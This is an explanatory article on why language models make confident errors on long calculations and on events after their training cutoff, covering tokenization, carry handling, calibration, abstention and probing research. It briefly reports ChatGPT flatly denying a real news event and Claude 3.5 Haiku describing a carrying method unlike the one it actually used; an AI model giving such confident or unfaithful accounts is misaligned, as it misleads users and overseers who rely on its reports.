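# Why language models give confident wrong answers to long calculations and about very recent events

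## What counts as a confident error, and what it means not to know

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They get most everyday questions right, and get some wrong in the same tone. A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) would reserve the word "hallucination" for such errors. They treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis that the reader can weigh. Long calculations and very recent events both produce confident errors, but for largely different reasons.

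Suppose someone asks a model, "What is 48263917504682135976 + 31520846375319742608? Write just the answer." The wording comes from *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. A typical error would be to answer 79784763870001878584 when the correct sum is 79784763880001878584. Only the tenth digit is wrong, which makes the answer ten billion too small, and nothing about it looks suspicious. At 20 digits, most of the models tested, a 2025 generation that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, already made a noticeable number of mistakes.

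On the morning of January 3, 2026, hours after US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reporters at Wired asked several chatbots why it had happened. They used the free default versions, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search product built on language models, also rejected the premise, attributing the reports to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, calls such systems "plausibility engines", a description that fits both the sum and ChatGPT's denial.

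### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short runs of digits. GPT-5's software splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so the first number above reaches the model as 482, 639, 175, 046, 821, 359 and 76. Bie and colleagues found strong evidence that the Gemini 2.5 models read each digit as a separate token.

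In one run, called a forward pass, the network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model therefore writes a sum from its leading digit onwards, as *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes for the small open model Qwen3-4B. People adding on paper start with the last digit, because carries start there. With three-digit tokens, the right and wrong answers above differ only in the fourth token, which is 800 in the right answer and 700 in the wrong one. To favour 800, the network must already have accounted for the carry from 2 + 9 in the fourteenth column, which passes left through three columns that each add up to 9 before it reaches the tenth digit.

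Many models can also generate intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps become part of the input to later passes, so a model can work through a calculation one column at a time. This changes the results a great deal. In *Sketchpad* (2026), with models at their high-reasoning setting, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of 220 sums and products right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207, and all the errors were on the longest sums. Short problems may not need the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 98.5% of four-digit multiplications correctly without visible reasoning.

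A model learns about the world from its training data, the large body of text it was trained to predict. That text stops at a cutoff date, which the developer gave as September 2024 for the ChatGPT version in Wired's test, sixteen months before the raid. Such dates are approximate, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that they can be off by a few months. Later facts can reach the model only through its input. A user may type them in, or the model may make a tool call, which is a request in a set format that prompts the surrounding software to run a web search or a piece of code and add the result to the input. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT Wired's question again two days after the raid, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly.

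### Three things called confidence

Token probability is the number the network assigns to the next piece of text. Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses about its own answer, such as "I'm 90% sure". Assured wording is a style with few or no hedges such as "probably".

Suppose that at the fourth token of the sum a model gives 700 a probability of 0.55 and 800 a probability of 0.42, and it prints 700. The reader sees twenty digits with no hedge, so the answer looks certain. If the reader asks how sure it is, the model might output "95%". It predicts that figure as new text, and nothing in the procedure makes it match the 0.55, though training can teach the model to bring the two closer together.

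Even token probability can give different confidence figures for the same answer. If each of the answer's seven tokens had a probability of 0.97, the whole answer would have a probability of 0.97 to the seventh power, about 0.81, while the average per token would still be 0.97. Researchers report both figures as "the model's confidence". Studies disagree about whether token probability or stated confidence is the better guide, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how confidence is measured, even when the answers stay the same. Because free-text answers can word the same fact in many ways, researchers often sample several answers and see how far they agree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures this agreement alongside the other three signals.

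*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely these signals agree. The researchers asked 30 open models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with token probabilities on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was higher, at 0.483, for averages over whole tasks, but those averages don't help someone decide whether to trust a particular answer.

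In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) evaluated five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. The models got 16 to 29% right. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities on the same questions. These gaps were much less consistent on easier tests. Hedging words are little better as a measure of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the internal confidence behind one marker generally overlapped with that behind another. Most of this evidence comes from open models, because many commercial products do not expose token probabilities, so it may not apply to the strongest systems.

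### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time on the answers it gives at 80% confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

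ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | share right in b − mean confidence in b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and the sum runs over all groups. Karmakar and Chatterjee use ten groups of equal width. An invented set of 100 answers that fall into only three groups illustrates the arithmetic.

| Confidence group | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
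|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Total | 100 | 0.81 | 0.70 | | ECE = 0.130 |

The model's confidence is slightly too low in the lowest group and too high in the others. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the underconfidence cannot cancel the overconfidence.

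On real answers, the score depends heavily on how confidence is measured. For Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee report 0.125 with token probability and 0.707 with stated confidence. The gap between the two measures also varies by language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), they scored about equally on multiple-choice questions in English, but in African languages the error was 0.429 for token probability and 0.561 for stated confidence.

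A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores are useless. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it answers 100 questions, a reader can't tell which 60 answers are right. The model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5, the score of the model that always reports 0.6, means separation no better than chance.

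A real experiment produced a similar result. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tests whether probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a model's internal activations, can detect a rare kind of conflict over time-dependent facts. The probes had mostly learned how rare the conflict was, so their calibration error was below 0.02 even though their AUROC was only between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

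Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A model that states 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong discriminates perfectly between its right and wrong answers, but it is badly calibrated if it is often wrong. Anyone who noticed the pattern could fix the calibration by reading 99% as 100% and 95% as 0%.

Discrimination matters most for abstention, declining to answer because the answer is not known. The obvious rule is to answer when confidence is above a threshold and abstain when it is below, with the threshold depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Under this rule, a model whose confidence is always 0.6 can only answer everything or nothing. Yona and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and errors on 25% of its answers. Cutting those errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct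 answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, it still meant discarding about 28%.

Real models' decisions about whether to answer look similarly rough. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) counts an abstention as correct when the model would otherwise have been wrong. With the open model gpt-oss-120b on nine sets of questions, a rule based on token probability made the correct choice 60.6% of the time, and one based on stated confidence did so 58.7% of the time. Some of the questions in the paper have no agreed answer or rest on a false premise. The Maduro question, however, had a true premise and a definite answer, and ChatGPT asserted the opposite instead of abstaining.

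### What the question settles and what the world settles

A wrong answer to a sum and a wrong answer to a news question can look the same to a reader, since both are fluent. But the two numbers being added determine the sum, so the question contains everything needed to work it out and to catch a mistake.

An old schoolroom check catches this error without a calculator, a search or a second attempt at the sum. A number leaves the same remainder on division by 9 as the sum of its digits does. The digits of the two addends add up to 96 and 84, which leave remainders of 6 and 3, so the total should be divisible by 9. The digits of the correct answer add up to 108, which is divisible by 9, but those of the wrong answer add up to 107, which is not. The check misses some errors, such as two swapped digits.

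No such check exists for the raid. If two worlds were identical until September 2024 and the raid later took place in only one of them, the same training would produce the same model in both. Without search, the model would give the same range of replies to the same question in either world, so if it flatly denied the raid, it would be right only by luck. The wording of the question may be a clue, since people who ask why something happened often have reason to think it did, but they also ask about rumours and hoaxes. The best a model can do unaided is recognise and say that the event, if real, would fall after its training.

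Someone can be uncertain because they lack information or because they have not worked out what their information implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an observer who knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss the observer has not seen, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the observer has not worked out. Thinking harder can resolve only the uncertainty about the digit. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) attributes this second kind of uncertainty to "limited reasoning ability".

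A model that must answer at once, with no written reasoning, may lack the computation to work out a very long product, even though the question determines every digit. It then does not know the answer in the ordinary sense. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that a good reasoner who cannot yet compute a far-off digit of π should give each possibility about 10%, and similar probabilities would suit a model facing a digit it has not worked out. More work can end this kind of ignorance, whereas more work on the same information about the raid only produces a more elaborate guess.

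Models also differ in how they respond when they lack the information. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on dated events to find where each model's knowledge ends. Gemma 3-4B refused to answer 13% of questions about later events, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99%. Neither model had the answers, so the difference reflects how their developers trained them to respond.

A question about a scheduled event can involve both a computation and missing information. Suppose a model whose data ends in September 2024 is asked who won the US presidential election that November. US law puts the vote on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, so the model can compute the date, November 5. It can also know the candidates from its data, but it cannot know the winner. If it names one without qualification, it is guessing, though with two main candidates it may well be right. *LLMLagBench* leaves out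 questions about scheduled events because a model could answer some of them without having seen any news.

A share price is a harder case, because older data still helps a model estimate the price it doesn't know. Say a share stood at $100 when the training data ended and typically moves by about 8% in a month. One month later, $92 to $108 is a sensible range. If monthly moves are independent, the spread grows with the square root of time, so after sixteen months it is four times as wide, roughly $68 to $132. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related point that models with fresher knowledge should forecast better where recent trends matter, even without a search. A model that doesn't know today's price can therefore still give a useful, calibrated answer, such as "I don't know, but probably between $68 and $132". Answering only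 "$100" would be a confident error on almost any day.

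## How models add and multiply, and where long calculations fail

A language model learns to add by predicting text that contains sums, not by being programmed to, so researchers have to work out what method it uses. They record the network's activations, the numbers it computes between question and answer, and alter some of them to see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses sums whose answer fits in one token, so that the model computes the whole answer in a single forward pass.

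### Inside a short sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for part of the network from features, units that each respond to a recognisable pattern, and followed how the features influence one another. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On a parallel path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

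The size estimate can be rough, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is closest to 95. But an estimate of 89 is closer to 85, so the model would get the last digit right and the tens digit wrong.

The last-digit path works like the addition table that children memorise, and Haiku uses it for more than sums. The same "6 + 9" feature was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998. Asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Haiku instead described carrying the 1, as taught at school. The researchers' method for studying the model gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe are the successes.

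Some older open models represent numbers in a form that would suit both paths. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Answering directly, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In each model, the activations for a number fit a helix, a coil that climbs steadily as it turns. The height gives the number's size. The fit needs four rates of turning at once, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the angles give the number's remainder when divided by each of these.

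We can picture 36 + 59 on four dials. On the dial that goes round once every 10 units, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Adding the two angles turns the hand one and a half times round, to 5. On the dial that goes round once every 100 units, the angles add up to 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. A small error in the angle could easily turn 95 into 94 or 96 on the 100-dial, where one unit is 3.6 degrees. The same error is less likely to change the result on the 10-dial, where one unit is 36 degrees, or on the 2-dial, which separates odd numbers from even ones and where one unit is 180 degrees.

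In GPT-J, layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two helices to the last token of the question, layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. When the researchers replaced a number's real activations with points from their fitted helix, most of the effect on the answer remained. They could not isolate the operation that combines the two angles.

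In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and found a less orderly method, which they call a "bag of heuristics". When Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, for example, one neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. Each has a small effect, but together they give 158 the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, some 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers, and 91% of those neurons fitted a rule that a person could describe.

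Switching off every neuron for one kind of rule cut accuracy on the relevant sums by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The other rules made up for much of what those neurons had contributed. The sums the model got wrong had more applicable rules, on average, than the sums it got right, but the rules' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) lists the three accounts as alternatives, but they overlap a good deal. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be part of a size estimate like Haiku's, and one that responds to a remainder could be reading a dial. None of the accounts resembles the school method of starting at the right and carrying.

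Researchers still disagree about whether the network combines these pieces into a single representation of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it does, and that later layers read this representation. Nikankin and colleagues think many separate rules each add support for certain answers, and they call an earlier account based on the same periodic patterns "only a partial view". Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. The evidence from GPT-J falls somewhere between the two accounts. Formulas that use only the helix gave about 75% of the performance of its most important neurons, so something else accounts for the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the Clock may be one method among several, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum mattered less, which makes the gap between the two accounts fairly small.

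Naganna and colleagues found that Llama 3 models use a compact set of these neurons whether a sum is written in symbols, as a word problem or in Python code. They took sums that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Because the copied activations already favoured the right answer, the result shows where the answer forms more than why the other run failed.

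All of this applies to answers that are one token long. A 20-digit answer takes seven or twenty tokens, depending on how the model splits numbers, and the model has to get the first token right before it has written any of the others.

### Carries that have to come early

A model writes the leading digit first, so it has to predict every carry. When it adds two numbers, the next column to the right usually shows whether there will be a carry. If the digits in that column add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to 9, there is a carry only if that column receives one from its right.

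Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so looking one column ahead is enough to determine the carry 90% of the time, and looking two ahead is enough 99% of the time. But a 100-digit sum has many places where several columns in a row could each add up to 9, and the 20-digit sum in the previous section has three such columns in a row. Bie and colleagues cite a study of smaller models that attributes their carry errors to failing to anticipate carries that pass through several columns.

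Wen and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B doesn't handle carries as whole numbers at all. In their account the network estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and in effect rounds it down. The potential at a column is what everything to its right adds up to, measured in units of that column:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ.

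For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 and the units digits to 3 + 2 + 6 = 11. The potential into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5. The carry makes that 6, and the answer is 651.

The network's estimate of the potential is noisy. Wen and colleagues assume that the noise follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when the noise takes the estimate below the whole number beneath it or up to the next one. If δ is the fractional part of the potential, the chance of an error is

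P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than z standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose σ is 0.1. A potential of 1.51 lies 5.1 standard deviations above 1 and 4.9 below 2, so the chance of an error in either direction is less than one in a million. Replacing 392 with 343 makes the problem no harder for a person, but the last two digits of the three numbers, 23, 43 and 36, now add up to 102, so the potential is 1.02. That is only 0.2 standard deviations above 1, which gives the model about a 42% chance of losing the carry and starting its answer with a 5, when the true sum is 602.

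To test the formula, Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and told it to output only the answer. Errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number and were rare around the halfway points. The formula explained about 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80), with a fitted noise of 0.05. Adding four numbers raised the noise to 0.12, and adding five raised it to 0.25. Putting those values into the formula gives these chances of a wrong carry:

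| Carry potential | Three numbers (σ = 0.05) | Four numbers (σ = 0.12) | Five numbers (σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 34% | 43% | 47% |
| 1.10 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 1.51 | practically 0 | 0.003% | 5% |

With five numbers, no potential is safe any more.

The researchers also pushed activations along the direction that separates one carry from the next. In two cases close to a whole number, the digit changed to a neighbouring one after pushes of 0.1 and 0.3 on their scale. Two cases further away needed pushes of about 0.5. So the quantity they measured seems to influence the digit, at least in this model.

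In one of their real examples, such an error barely changed the answer. The sum 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 is 1315288899060, but Qwen3-4B wrote 1315289000060. The first wrong digit was the seventh, where the potential was 0.90, so there was nothing to carry. The model carried anyway, then wrote 000 instead of 899, which made the total 101,000 too high, out of about 1.3 trillion.

The evidence comes mainly from one small model that reads each digit as a separate token, and a minority of its errors seem to come from adding a column wrongly. The formula also predicts frequent errors on long runs of nines. At the tenth digit of the 20-digit sum, the potential is 1.0002, which gives the model about a 50% chance of getting the carry right at any of the fitted noise levels. A model that reliably gets such sums right must have far less noise, or some exact way of following a carry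 through the nines.

### What goes wrong at up to 100 digits

Larger models fail in similar places. Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 random additions of two numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 in all, and told it to write only the answer. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B. Without code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better. Rewording the prompt made no significant difference.

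Two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The first is mishandling a close carry, which occurs when a column adds up to 9 or 10, including any incoming carry. The model carries from the 9 or fails to carry from the 10, so the next digit to the left is off by one. The second is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted left or right. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the calculation becomes 5555550 + 123456, which is 5679006. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments.

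The most common misalignment matched the number of digits in a model's tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which use three-digit tokens, most often slipped by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma, which use single-digit tokens, most often slipped by one, and they misaligned more often overall. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that they split evenly into three-digit tokens. Bie and colleagues think that longer tokens may help, but that mixing token lengths undoes some of the benefit.

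Close carries follow a simpler pattern. A column total of 9 or 10 means that the carry potential passed to the left lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which is where Wen and colleagues' formula puts most of the errors. Bie and colleagues ignore the exact position within that range and assume that a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. It gets the first one right with probability 1 − p. It gets the first two right with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and each further close carry multiplies the result by 1 − p again. With n close carries, the chance of a correct sum is

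(1 − p)ⁿ

About one column in five is a close carry, so a 50-digit sum has around ten. If the chance of getting each one wrong, p, is 0.05, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It would be about 81% for a 20-digit sum, which has around four close carries, and 36% for a 100-digit sum, which has around twenty. Misalignments would lower these figures further. A model with this weakness becomes gradually less accurate as sums get longer, with no particular length at which it stops being able to add.

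To check the assumption that errors are independent, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. Under that assumption, the chance of exactly i successes before a failure should be p(1 − p)ⁱ, where p is the chance of an error at each close carry. Gemma 3 27B's results matched this formula well. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number, where they were generally more accurate.

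These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and the paper does not report its reasoning settings. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can use hidden reasoning before they answer, so it is unclear whether their error rates reflect answers with or without it. In the 2026 *Sketchpad* tests, newer models at a high-reasoning setting made few errors, and these were again on the longest problems.

### Products of the right size with the wrong digits

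Multiplication is harder than addition to do in a single forward pass. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the last digit depends on one pair of digits, but a middle digit can depend on four pairs and on a carry that can reach 30.

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small networks from scratch on only four-digit multiplication, with no written steps. When the digits were run together as usual, the network got 1% of products exactly right. With a space between digits, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The researchers guess that each space helps because the network has no digit to represent there and can use the position to prepare the next one. They found that the activations at these spaces encoded the carry, and that replacing them with activations for a different carry changed the digit accordingly. The network learned the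 middle digits last, and its remaining errors were almost always off by one.

So a network can learn to carry properly if its training and the format of the numbers require it. Satariyan and colleagues consider this consistent with the bag of heuristics, since ordinary text never requires a model to learn a systematic carry. Their network did even better when it could write out its steps, reaching 100%.

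General-purpose models of a similar vintage are the subject of Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to three digits by four, and had them answer directly. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% of the true product on average. (GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, rarely gets even four-digit products wrong without visible reasoning.)

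Wen and colleagues' formula did not work for multiplication, although Bolton and colleagues expected it to because long multiplication ends in an addition. On products of two-digit numbers, the best fit was worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere (R² = −1.74). One likely reason is that carries in multiplication are much larger and more varied. With three numbers to add, the potential stays below 3, but for 99 × 99 it reaches 17 at the hundreds column. Accuracy was still lower when there was more carrying.

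The errors followed a different pattern. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right one's parity. This fits the idea of separate dials, in which a network can still track whether a digit is odd or even after losing its exact value. In the highest columns, this pattern gave way to off-by-one errors, as in addition.

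The parity effect may not be general. It was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Those last two got under 30% of the products right, so they may have been guessing too often to show any pattern. More accurate models don't necessarily show a stronger effect either. Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than its larger counterpart but showed a weaker effect.

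Errors like these are hard to spot because of what survives them. Suppose a model says that 47 × 83 is 3,921, when the answer is 3,901. A reader who rounds the numbers gets 50 × 80 = 4,000, which is close. Multiplying the last digits gives 21, so the answer should end in 1, and it does. The two quick checks that people use are for rough size and last digit, the same two properties that Haiku works out on its parallel paths. If a model gets those right and slips in between, the slip is where nobody looks. (The remainder check from the previous section would catch this one.)

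Errors are harder to notice in longer numbers. The missing carry in the 20-digit sum changes the total by about one part in eight billion. A misaligned sum is easier to notice. Anyone who estimates the total will see that 5679006 is too large, since it is more than eight times the correct 679011, but few readers estimate the sum of two 60-digit numbers.

### Errors that breed errors

Many calculations are chains of easy steps, such as adding up a page of expenses. The (1 − p)ⁿ rule applies to them too, with p as the chance of an error at each step, so small differences in p matter a great deal. A model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, while one that errs on 0.1% has an even chance of completing 693.

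Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this arithmetic to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. They then tested whether the error rate stays constant along the chain. They gave models a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The model was given both the list and the plan, so it only had to carry out the plan.

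Without written reasoning, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is inconsistent with a nearly perfect start. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the next number properly, even if the total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell, so the models were making new mistakes more often as they went on.

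Sinha and colleagues tested whether models lose accuracy in long conversations because of the length itself or because of earlier mistakes. They gave the models made-up histories in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Length alone somewhat reduced the accuracy of the smaller models, while very large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history. But accuracy fell for large and small models alike as the share of wrong totals rose.

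Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. In their explanation, a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem, but deleting the earlier turns helped. Someone who spots a wrong total in a long chat may therefore do better to start a new chat than to continue.

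Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Training that rewards right answers may also have weakened the models' tendency to continue the pattern of the preceding text.

Written reasoning also lets a model take more steps correctly in one reply. The researchers listed many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Answering directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. With written reasoning, in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors are independent, these scores imply an error rate of about one step in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about one in 10,000 for GPT-5.

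## Whether a model can tell that its calculation is wrong

When a model writes a wrong digit, its activations may still contain information that indicates the right one. Researchers have found such information in several open models, but those models make little use of it. The information helps a reader only if the model can use it to correct the digit or at least report some doubt. A model's account of its own calculation can also be unrelated to what it computed.

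### The right digit behind a wrong answer

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to add pairs of three-digit numbers without explanation. It got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of those, so the researchers concentrated on that digit. They recorded the model's activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, and trained probes to read from them both the hundreds digit the model was about to write and that of the true sum.

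On 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, the best probes decoded both digits with over 90% accuracy in the last layers. One of these probes only finds a plane in the activations and decodes the digit from an angle on it, like the position of a hand on a dial. It did about as well as a small neural network, while a probe that treated the digit as a position along a straight line failed.

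Two such probes can be used together to detect errors, because a disagreement between them suggests that the model is about to write the wrong digit. Sun and colleagues tried five detector designs. Most were over 90% accurate and some approached 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Because the activations also contain the two numbers being added, Sun and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on correct answers was simply learning to add them. They trained probes at layer 5 of the model's 26 layers to read the digits of the two numbers, and these were 88 to 100% accurate. Probes for the true sum became accurate only in much later layers. If those probes had been doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded as soon as the two numbers were readable. Sun and colleagues think Gemma's late layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, not necessarily a clean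 copy, and that a probe can refine this information while the model's own output step may fail to decode it.

The accuracy figure also may not carry over to ordinary use, because half the answers in the test set were wrong, compared with about 1% in ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of right ones. Out of 10,000 sums, it would flag about 94 of the 104 wrong answers and 990 of the 9,896 right ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be wrong.

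Wen and colleagues found a similar signal in Qwen3-4B when it added three ten-digit numbers. At one of the middle digits, simple probes on the final layer predicted the digit the model was about to write with 98.8% accuracy and the correct digit with 94.9%. A probe trained directly to tell correct digits from errors reached only 82.4%. In their account, activations for correct digits cluster together, while those for errors mostly lie in the gaps between neighbouring digits. The change from one to the other is gradual, and the network has no separate marker for errors.

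### Larger models and longer calculations

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment covers only one small model, one operation and neatly formatted equations. They got consistent results when they included subtraction, used numbers of up to five digits, or switched to another small model, Phi-3. They also tested Gemma on addition-only word problems with written reasoning. Detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these problems without further training, as long as the model wrote each step as an equation. When it could phrase the steps freely, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%.

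*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for larger models. The researchers studied six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Such models often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one, and the researchers trained probes to predict whether each of these was right. The probes generally had an AUROC above 0.7 on mathematics and logic problems, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a competition for secondary-school students. Probes tended to do better on larger models.

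Probes don't transfer perfectly from one kind of problem to another. For one eight-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on grade-school problems had an AUROC of 0.82 on problems of the same kind and 0.69 on AIME competition problems, where its calibration error rose to 0.25. Probes also did much worse on a version of that model that hadn't been trained in long written reasoning.

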